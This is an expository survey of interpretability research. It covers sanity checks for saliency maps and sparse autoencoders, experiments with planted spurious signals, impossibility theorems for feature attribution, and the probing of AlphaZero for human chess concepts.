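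Later researchers, including Saphra and Wiegreffe, have often read the BERT result as a case of polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Mechanistic researchers usually explain polysemanticity by superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues offered a different explanation, in which neuron 221 might not encode songs or dates at all. To tell which is right, a researcher would need to look at weaker activations as well as the sentences that activate the neuron most strongly, and to change the neuron's activation and see how the output changes.

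### Whether researchers follow the advice

The study's advice was to test an interpretation on several datasets. This became more important when language models began writing interpretations, because nobody could check thousands of them by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the older model GPT-2. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8. In its announcement, OpenAI took this to mean that each one explained most of its neuron's behaviour when the neuron was most active.

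Cunningham and colleagues used a similar method for sparse autoencoders. A language model read passages that strongly activated a feature, wrote a description of the feature, and used it to predict the feature's activations on other passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. When the researchers tested the descriptions only on random passages, scores fell considerably, though the autoencoder features still did better than the alternatives. All the passages came from one collection of web text.

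In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic set out to correct their team's earlier reliance on top examples by dividing each feature's activations into 11 ranges and sampling from all of them. When a feature for Arabic script was strongly active, 98% of the text was in that script, but when it was barely active, only 25% was, a difference that top examples alone would miss. The researchers also trained an autoencoder on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, to see which features came from the text alone. Many of this autoencoder's features responded to single words or word pieces, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others.

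Sampling across the range has since become common. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tests a feature's description on five examples from each tenth of the feature's activation range and on 20 random passages that don't activate it. In 2026 Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, offered a related EleutherAI score that samples from different parts of the range. Huang, Geiger and colleagues proposed stricter tests in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Under these tests, a neuron should respond to all mentions of the concept in its description and to nothing else, and changing its activation should have the effect that the description implies.

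Researchers have been less consistent about using several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) has a section on the BERT illusion and draws each neuron's examples from at least two parts of a large, varied text collection, though it acknowledges that the illusion could still occur. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) compares autoencoders with the original models on five datasets. But in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues trained every autoencoder on the same collection of web text, though they varied the models and layers.

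Examples from a single source can miss much of what activates a feature. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a feature whose published examples on Neuronpedia did not include "endforeach", a programming keyword. When researchers placed candidate words in six short templates, "endforeach" was one of the two words that activated the feature most in every template.

Later work has adopted the term "interpretability illusion" more widely than the advice. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) uses it for the mistakes that careful evaluation of neuron descriptions can prevent. The forum post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* applies it to steering, where a smooth average effect can hide many examples that move in the wrong direction.

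Later work supports the comparison with random directions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) gives its main finding in its title. Korznikov and colleagues built autoencoders in which some parts stayed random or close to their random starting values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test that used the features to edit what a model knows, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72. Even evidence from changing a model's activations therefore needs a random baseline.

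## Tests of whether explanations can be relied on

Researchers at Google had been checking explanations against random baselines since 2018. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo, Been Kim and colleagues made saliency maps for a trained image classifier, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and made the maps again. The randomized network has learned nothing, so if its maps look much like the originals, the originals can't be showing what the trained network learned.

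They illustrated the idea with a simple model, *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Its derivatives are *w*₁ and *w*₂, so an explanation based on derivatives has to change when the weights do. In deep networks, they randomised all the weights, either at once or in a cascade from layer to layer. They also randomised individual layers separately. In a second test, they retrained the network on photographs with shuffled labels.

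Some popular methods failed such tests. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that maps from two of them, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the network's weights or training data. Guided backpropagation computes derivatives, as a simple saliency map does, but discards negative values as it works back through the network. Kim says on her homepage that some maps from trained and random networks cannot be told apart by eye.

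Defenders of these methods questioned the test and how widely its result applies. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the task. If a photograph contains only one object, maps from very different networks may all highlight it. The researchers therefore made images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and these maps looked different from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found methods that don't modify the derivatives do respond to randomised weights. The 2018 result is therefore a reason to distrust particular methods rather than saliency maps in general.

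### Planted signals in X-rays

A saliency map can depend on a network's weights and still not help anyone find a fault in the network. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people find such faults. Its hypothetical example is an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

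The team, which included Kim, built such models deliberately. The models sorted children's hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, graded knee arthritis or identified dog breeds. The team planted a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images for one class. They then added the same signal to test images that the model had not placed in that class. If more than 85% of those images switched to the class, they called the model "spurious". In a "normal" model, fewer than 10% switched, for every signal and class.

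They compared four kinds of saliency map: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. They measured the similarity of two maps on a scale where 1 means identical. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The table gives the results for hand X-rays. The "ideal map" highlights only the planted signal.

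| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged X-rays, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged X-rays, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal models, both on untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Spurious model on blurred X-rays, and the ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

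All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it (first row), but they also tended to highlight it when the model ignored it (second row). An engineer who saw a highlighted tag therefore could not be sure that the model had relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone who knew where to look.

The third row is about an engineer who has no tagged X-rays to examine. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. Their results clearly support this only for guided backpropagation, which gave much the same maps for both models. The other methods gave maps that were only weakly similar. Still, the engineer has no normal version of her model to compare it with, and two sound models might also produce different maps.

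TCAV did better when the researchers knew what to test. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, and was less prone to false alarms, but it missed the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal models. ACE is meant to find concepts automatically, but its first step, cutting images into segments, isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

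The third type of explanation ranked training images by their estimated influence on a prediction. For a tagged X-ray, a spurious model's most influential training images included more tagged ones. Again, the engineer would have to choose a tagged image and notice what the top-ranked images had in common.

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned some participants, chosen at random, about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

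| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the spurious model, which is the basis for the paper's pessimistic title. The explanations did have some effect, since even without a warning, people who saw any of the three rated the spurious model 3, significantly lower than the 4 from those who saw none. Those with SmoothGrad or TCAV also rated it below the normal model, while the influential images seem to have made people warier of both models. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an engineer who gave that rating might well approve the model. Earlier, Kim and colleagues had likewise found that 50 people did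 little better than guess when they used saliency maps to tell what a model relied on.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) soon disputed the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the user does not know the signal, and according to its subtitle, some "may be effective". Such a score can establish that an explanation contains evidence of a fault, but a study with people is needed to find out whether anyone would notice it.

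### Planted shortcuts in text

Saliency methods for text can give opposite rankings to the same word. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used LIT to examine how a BERT model had classified a film review that mentioned "eastwood". One method ranked the name as the most important word, two ranked it last, and a fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model associated certain names with good reviews could not have used these rankings to check.

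The team, from Google Research, planted shortcuts to find out which methods to believe. Real models do learn such shortcuts. Earlier researchers had found that BERT models trained on film reviews largely ignored the text when it contained a rating like "3 out of 10". Bastings and colleagues invented two new words, written #0 and #1, and used them in three ways:

- In the single-word shortcut, #0 or #1 alone determined the label.
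- In the context shortcut, the word determined the label only if another special word was also present.
- In the ordered-pair shortcut, both words were present and the label depended on which came first.

The researchers added altered examples to three datasets, making each 20% larger, and trained BERT and an older type of network, the LSTM. To check that the models had learned the shortcuts, they tested them on texts whose labels depended only on the planted words. The models scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. A correct saliency method should therefore identify the planted words.

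Precision was the share of planted words that a method ranked at the top. If a shortcut used two words and only one was among the method's top two, precision was 0.5. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Average of the gradient's entries | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
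| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, with a mask (BERT) or unknown word (LSTM) as baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, which fits a linear model to 3,000 versions of the text with words replaced | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The length of the gradient was excellent for BERT but often poor for the LSTM. For the LSTM, gradient times input had a precision of 1.0 on single words in all three datasets, but only 0.35 on the context shortcut in long film reviews. LIT later offered these two calculations for debugging prompts, so the choice between them matters.

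Small details also mattered. The methods in the first two rows of the table use the same gradient, a list of numbers for each word, and differ only in how they reduce each list to one score. If a method averages the numbers, positive and negative ones can cancel. Other researchers had used averages to look for single-word shortcuts and found them only 12–13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute that low rate to the averaging.

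This result is more useful to developers than a general warning about saliency maps, because it shows which method to use for a particular model and type of fault. Developers can repeat the procedure with their own models, but they have to guess the type of shortcut before planting one like it. The study also covered only English texts with two possible labels, and each result came from a single training run.

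### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

Experiments like these don't rule out that a better attribution method would work. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a large family of methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, has a built-in limit. Blair Bilodeau did the work as an intern at Google Brain, and Kim was a co-author. The limit follows from two properties that had made these methods attractive.

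Both methods compare an input *x* with a baseline, which may be a single input, such as a black image, or a collection of inputs, such as the training data. Let φ*ⱼ* be the attribution to feature *j*. A method is complete if the attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

Σ*ⱼ* φ*ⱼ* = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)]

Here *X* is an input drawn from the baseline. Linearity applies when a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, such as *f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂). The attribution to feature 1 must then be the same as if *f*₁ were the whole model.

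Even when an attribution meets these requirements, people often want to know something else, such as whether the output would rise if a feature increased slightly. Suppose a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Completeness then fixes the feature's attribution at *f*(1) − *f*(0).

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
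| 3*x* − 2*x*² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2*x* − *x*² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2*x*² − 3*x* + 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The first three models all have an attribution of 1, but at the input the first model's output is rising, the second's is falling and the third's is flat. The fourth model has a negative attribution, although its output is rising as fast as the first's. If the feature were a loan applicant's credit score and the output were the chance of approval, the applicant could not tell from the attribution whether a slightly higher score would help.

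Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this can happen at any input to a sufficiently flexible model. If a model depends only on feature *j*, linearity and completeness force that feature's attribution to equal the output at *x* minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the model far from *x* can change this average while leaving the model the same near *x*. A suitable change can therefore produce any attribution, whatever the model's behaviour near *x*.

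To state what this means for a user, they treated the problem as a statistical test. The user sees the attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of the model, such as "rising" and "falling". Let specificity be the chance of answering correctly for the worst-case rising model, and sensitivity the same for the worst-case falling model. For any complete and linear method,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

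A user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each, for a total of 1. A user who always answers "rising" gets 1 and 0, which is the same total. No way of reading the attribution can guarantee a higher one.

The theorem needs two assumptions, which ordinary neural networks usually meet. Some of the baseline must lie outside the region the user is asking about, and the possible models must include ones made of straight pieces joined together. The theorem does not apply if the user knows that the model is linear, in which case most attribution methods work. It also doesn't cover methods that lack the two properties, including the plain gradient, which correctly describes sufficiently small changes. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP is usually wrong about the models people train.

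Bilodeau and colleagues tested typical cases separately. They trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then changed single features by up to 10% of their range. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result is less relevant to how people use saliency maps, because each feature was a single pixel, while people look for bright regions.

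A complete method divides up the difference in output between the baseline and the input, and it does so correctly in the example, since going from 0 to 1 raises the first three outputs by 1. A defender could therefore also reply that such a method was never meant to predict the effects of small changes, but people do use attributions for that purpose. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero, the kind of attribution SHAP computes, as evidence that certain entry criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. Their theorem shows that this inference isn't valid in general.

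*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a short proof that researchers also cannot keep completeness while dropping the baseline. If a model always outputs 5, no feature affects its output, so every attribution should be 0. But without a baseline, completeness requires the attributions to add up to 5.

When two features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in that case no ranking of features can be faithful to the model, stable and complete all at once. The authors checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics.

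Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then testing the model directly. Suppose the user wants to know whether changing one feature by 5% can change the output by more than 1%, in a model whose output can't change faster than its input. By their formula, five random trials would detect such an effect at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of trials needed rises steeply when features may act together. For ten features, they estimate about 20,000 trials for 90% sensitivity.

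### Advice that helped even when it was unreliable

Researchers can also test explanations on people by measuring how well they do the task the explanation is supposed to help with. Das, Kim and Chernova did this with a cooking game in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022). Players ran a restaurant kitchen and had to deliver several meals on time. A planning program gave them suggestions, some of which the researchers had deliberately made bad.

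The suggestions came in three forms. One was a plain instruction, such as "Chop the tomato." Another added everything the action might contribute to (the salad, the pasta or the veggie burger). The third named only the subgoal the planner was working towards, as in "Chop the tomato for the salad meal."

The study had 105 participants, 15 in each of seven groups. Three groups received good advice in one of the three forms, three received advice that was about 85% accurate, and one received none. To make a bad suggestion, the researchers replaced the right action with one for a different, later meal. The suggestion still sounded plausible, but following it would make a meal late.

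Players who knew the subgoal avoided more of the bad suggestions than players given either of the other forms, and the difference was significant in one of the two games with advice. They followed the good suggestions about as often as the others. The subgoal probably helped by exposing the mistake. If the salad is due first, an instruction to chop a tomato for the pasta is obviously wrong, while "Chop the tomato" could be right.

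Everyone then played a last game without advice. The two groups that had seen subgoals, one with good advice and one with flawed advice, delivered their meals with the least delay. Both did significantly better than players who had received flawed instructions with no reasons. In a talk summarised in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim said that flawed advice with a goal was as good for training people as perfect advice with a goal. But with only 15 people per group, a moderate difference between them could easily have gone undetected.

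These explanations had an advantage over saliency maps because the planner already organised its actions by meal, so the researchers could read the subgoal directly from the planner instead of inferring it from a network's activations. Das and colleagues defined the subgoals in advance and tested only novices, so the result may not extend to doctors or to models without explicit goals. But unlike a questionnaire about trust, their study recorded whether people rejected bad advice.

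These studies are partly encouraging for an agenda built on helping users. The cooking game shows that an explanation doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. TCAV helped people who knew what to look for, and doctors, engineers and other specialists often do have suspicions about a model. The What-If Tool and LIT also let users edit an input and run the model again, which is a small version of the direct testing that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

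The results are less encouraging for faults that nobody suspects. In those cases, an explanation that looks sensible may do harm by leading people to stop looking. Google's researchers had often presented explanations as a way to discover what a model had learned, but their own tests support a narrower use, which is to check an existing hypothesis with a method known to work for that type of model and fault.

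### Randomisation tests of mechanistic methods

Mechanistic researchers want to find out what a network has learned without having to guess it first, so they need methods that distinguish learned structure from other patterns. Kim and Bilodeau helped extend the criticism to one of these methods, feature visualisation, in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), a paper about its unreliability. Feature visualisations are synthetic images optimised to excite a unit, and Olah and his colleagues had used them to study image classifiers.

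In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues at the University of Bristol applied the 2018 randomisation test to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the activations of normal Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and of copies with random weights. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features, had another language model describe them, and tested whether the descriptions predicted where the features were active.

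For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control that gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared, the scores dropped to nearly chance. This suggests why a random network can score well. If "bank" always has the same embedding, a random network still responds to it consistently, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "bank" that is described accurately even though the network learned nothing.

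The features did differ in a way that the standard score missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words, using the entropy

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the activation that falls on word *i*. A feature that responds only to "bank" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of 2. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random models it stayed low. The autoencoders had therefore found something that came from training, even though their interpretability scores didn't show it.

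Results also depend on the network and the data. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively badly, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also cite a chess study in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because meaningful concepts are already sparse in the text.

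*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomised the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. Its best-known result is that partly random autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones. This result comes mainly from a version whose directions could move during training, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Each direction could therefore turn by up to about 37 degrees, which gives a unit vector a component of 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, this leaves plenty of room for learning.

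When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the autoencoder accounted for 58% of the variation in the model's activations at one setting, compared with 85% for a fully trained one. They also tested whether changing features could make a model say that Paris is in Japan without altering other facts about Paris. The frozen version scored about 0.6, well below the trained one. But both scored 0.70 at recognising concepts with a single feature. With more than 70,000 features, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

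Autoencoders may still have an advantage in finding unknown faults, because they produce a list of features that nobody had to think of beforehand. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* points out that they can separate many independent features, while an ordinary classifier finds only the most relevant one. The paper also examines the features that best predicted the labels in various datasets. Some were unrelated to the datasets' meaning, which might indicate a spurious correlation. Others had incorrect automatic descriptions, so an engineer who relied on the descriptions could still miss a fault.

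## Looking for human chess concepts in AlphaZero

A human concept found in a neural network may have come from training data that people made. Image classifiers learn from labels that people choose, and language models learn from text that people write. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, started with random weights and learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. It went on to beat top players and the best earlier chess programs.

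In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, released in November 2021, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. The team came from DeepMind and Google Brain and included Kim and Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion. Wattenberg, whom they thanked for comments in the first version, was a co-author of the revised version, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2022.

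AlphaZero's strength was another reason to study it. Researchers had already found human concepts in other networks, but those were no better than people at their tasks, and might have been easier to interpret for that reason. If a stronger, self-taught network worked in ways unrelated to human ideas, an explanation in familiar terms might sound plausible without being true. If it did contain familiar concepts, the team argued, other networks probably would too. That inference is less certain, because the rules of chess make some ideas, such as a threat to the queen, useful to any strong player.

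### Probing each block throughout training

AlphaZero combines a network with a search procedure. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every possible move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. The search uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue. McGrath and colleagues studied the network alone. Its main part has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 16,384 activations, 256 for each of the 64 squares.

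An analyst usually has to collect examples to make a concept activation vector. The team could instead use formulas, because programmers had already written many chess concepts into conventional programs. They took concepts from the evaluation code of one such program, Stockfish 8, and wrote 116 more. Each concept assigns a number to a position. A simple one is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. "Material" compares the worth of the two sides' pieces, and "mobility" compares how freely those pieces can move.

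For each graded concept, they fitted a linear probe to the activations *z* of one block, choosing weights *w* and a constant *b* to minimise

(1/*N*) Σₙ (*w* · *z*ₙ + *b* − *c*ₙ)² + λ Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ|

where *c*ₙ is the concept's value in position *n*. The second sum pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small part of the activations. A more flexible probe might work out the concept for itself instead of finding it in the network.

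The team trained each probe on between 50,000 and 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on other positions. They repeated this for every block and for copies of the network saved at many points during a million training steps. A "what-when-where plot" shows the results for one concept as a grid, with blocks along one axis and training steps along the other.

Take Stockfish's overall score for a position. The team measured how well a probe predicted it with

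*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *ĉ*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²

where *ĉ* is the probe's prediction and *c̄* is the average score. Suppose four test positions have scores of −2, 0, 1 and 3. Their average is 0.5, and their squared distances from it add up to 13. If the probe predicts −1, 1, 1 and 2, its squared errors add up to 3, so *r*² is 1 − 3/13, or about 0.77. A perfect probe would get 1, and one that always predicted the average would get 0.

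For the real network, *r*² was very low early in training and began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps it was above 0.75 after ten blocks. The grid includes two baselines, the board itself (block 0) and a network with random weights (step 0). Comparison with them shows that training made the score easier to read from the activations.

In 12 of the positions where the probe's errors were largest, it rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did. White could capture Black's queen in all 12. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this comes from a difference in how the programs search. Stockfish looks further ahead during an exchange of pieces, so its score for a position can leave out the coming capture. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, so its network has to anticipate some captures. This was the first combination of concept, block and training step the team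 tried, so they had not picked it for a neat result.

Many other concepts were similarly hard to detect until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they became easier to detect deeper in the network, through roughly the first ten blocks, and then levelled off. One exception was the threat of checkmate on the opponent's next move, which kept getting easier to detect all the way through the network. This suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead even without the search. Some concepts, particularly those about pawns, never became easy to detect.

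In well-trained networks, Stockfish's measures of threats and material were easier to read from early blocks than from late ones. The later blocks may discard this information after using it, or encode it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found a similar decline in a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, 2025). Probes recognized concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones.

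To look beyond concepts people had already named, McGrath and colleagues broke each block's activations down into 36 recurring patterns. One pattern in the third block counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most patterns in later blocks remained unexplained.

### What the probes could not show

The preprint acknowledges that probing measures correlation between concepts and activations, "and not causation in any forms". A probe for "can capture the queen" might have detected something else that usually accompanies a vulnerable queen. The study also left out TCAV's second step, which tests a concept's effect on the output.

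The usual way to test whether a network uses a concept is to change the concept in the input and see what happens, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. Researchers could change the activations instead, but the new activations might be unlike any that occur in play, and the later blocks might then produce nonsense.

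McGrath and colleagues contrasted their concept-based approach with work, including research on circuits, that seeks a "low-level mechanistic understanding" of a network by identifying the precise algorithm in each layer. They took a small step toward this by measuring which pieces on the board accompany each activation. Some activations in the first block, for instance, were high when a bishop or queen could move diagonally across the board. To explain a decision mechanistically, a researcher would have to trace how later blocks turn such signals into a representation of a threat and then into a choice of move.

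The team saw probing as a sensible step before a more laborious investigation, which they reasoned would probably fail if probing found no human concepts in AlphaZero's activations. Probing is also easy to automate, so they could follow well over 100 concepts through the whole of training, which gave a broader picture than a study of a single circuit could have.

### The order in which concepts became important

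McGrath and colleagues also asked how human concepts related to the network's estimate of who was winning. They fitted the model

*v̂* = tanh(*w* · *c* + *b*)

where *c* is now a list of concept values and *v̂* is a prediction of the network's value output. The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. When the list contained only the differences in the number of each type of piece, the weights approached the values that chess players use after about 128,000 steps. Players traditionally count a queen as worth nine pawns, for example.

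They then used six broader concepts from Stockfish. According to the PNAS version, material and space were the first concepts whose weights clearly differed from zero, at 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility did not clearly differ from zero until after 8,000 steps, and they grew substantially from 32,000 steps onwards. Beginners learn in roughly this order, starting with what the pieces are worth. The weights show which concepts predict the network's estimate, but the network might reach that estimate by other means.

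As a separate check, Kramnik studied games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw the other results. He thought the copy from 16,000 steps had only a crude understanding of material, and it lost all 100 games to the copy from 32,000 steps. He saw king safety as the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps. By 128,000 steps, the network was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. This is one expert's opinion, but it agrees well with the order in the fitted weights.

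### AlphaZero's openings and human history

The team next compared AlphaZero's first moves with those in five centuries of human games. They measured variety by entropy, which is 0 bits if every game starts with the same move. The last column gives the number of equally common moves that would produce each entropy.

| Games or network | Entropy of the first move | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|
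| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps (average of several runs) | 2.86 bits | 7.3 |

People began with a strong preference for advancing the king's pawn two squares and gradually took up alternatives, while AlphaZero began with no preference and narrowed its choices. Most of the narrowing happened quickly. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, the probability AlphaZero gave to four standard replies to the king's pawn opening rose from 20% to 80%.

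The comparison is uneven, however. The database has only 135 games from before 1800, and relatively expert players probably played most of them, while AlphaZero's record includes the games it played as a beginner. AlphaZero's training games also included random moves to encourage exploration, which helps keep its final entropy high.

The team trained AlphaZero four times, and its preferred reply to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, differed between runs. Two of the networks gave the Berlin Defence a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave almost as high a probability to the traditional alternative. Players had long considered the Berlin slightly worse until Kramnik championed it, and many now think the two replies are equally good.

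### Kim's keynote and the idea of a shared language

Kim presented the AlphaZero work in an invited talk at ICLR in 2022. Her abstract, *Beyond interpretability*, describes the goal of interpretability as engineering people's relationships with AI, partly through tools that produce explanations. She argued that researchers should also study AI systems "as scientific objects, in isolation and with humans". Her ultimate aim was an imperfect but useful language through which people could learn from AI.

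This shift followed partly from Kim's tests of explanation tools. The papers listed with TWIML AI's interview about the talk, *Studying Machine Intelligence with Been Kim* (2022), include the cooking game and the study of planted signals in X-rays. In an essay looking ahead to 2023, Kim wrote that people had been building explanation tools by intuition and trial and error. She compared this to drug development, where clinical trials are essential but biology helps researchers decide what to try.

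One of Kim's examples was a finding from the University of Tübingen that image networks rely more on texture than on shape. When a saliency map highlights the outline of an elephant, a viewer who knows this will consider that the network may have recognized the skin, instead of assuming that it recognized the shape. Kim's own work on broken shapes had a similar purpose. AIhub reported from the talk that she and her colleagues found that networks can fill in the missing sides of a triangle as people do, but only after they have learned to generalize.

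Kim pictured human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, with *H* for what people can represent and *M* for what a machine can represent. The overlap, *M* ∩ *H*, contains the concepts they share, and the rest of the machine's circle, *M* − *H*, contains what people have yet to learn. Her example was move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators found the move very strange, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour.

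TCAV and the probes in the first AlphaZero study could find only concepts in the overlap, because a person had to define each one. A shared language would enlarge the overlap. Kim expected people to need different languages for different tasks, such as construction and writing.

Kim still aimed to help people, but she now wanted experts to learn new concepts, whereas doctors could use TCAV with the vocabulary they already had. She does not mention the danger of losing control of advanced AI in either her abstract or her essay.

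### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

The first AlphaZero study ended with the question of whether people could learn something new from the network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, again including Kim, tried to answer it in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). PNAS published the final version in March 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

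They looked for concepts that might explain a plan, using AlphaZero's search as well as its network. For a given position, they took the continuation that the search rated best and a clearly worse one. Let *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ be the activations after *t* moves of each. They then looked for the vector *v* with the smallest total of absolute entries, Σ|*v*ᵢ|, that satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*

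together with some condition to rule out a vector of zeros, which would satisfy this trivially. Suppose there are only two activations. The better continuation gives (3, 1) and then (4, 1), and the worse one gives (1, 1) and then (2, 2). The vector (1, 0) qualifies, because 3 is at least 1 and 4 is at least 2. The vector (0, 1) fails at the second move. Comparing the best continuation with several worse ones leaves fewer vectors that qualify. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

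This method can find concepts without anyone naming them first, but many of the vectors will represent concepts that players already know or that are useful in only one position. The team therefore started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, then applied two filters.

The teachability filter used an earlier copy of AlphaZero as a student. This copy chose the same move as the fully trained network in less than 20% of the positions that illustrated a concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

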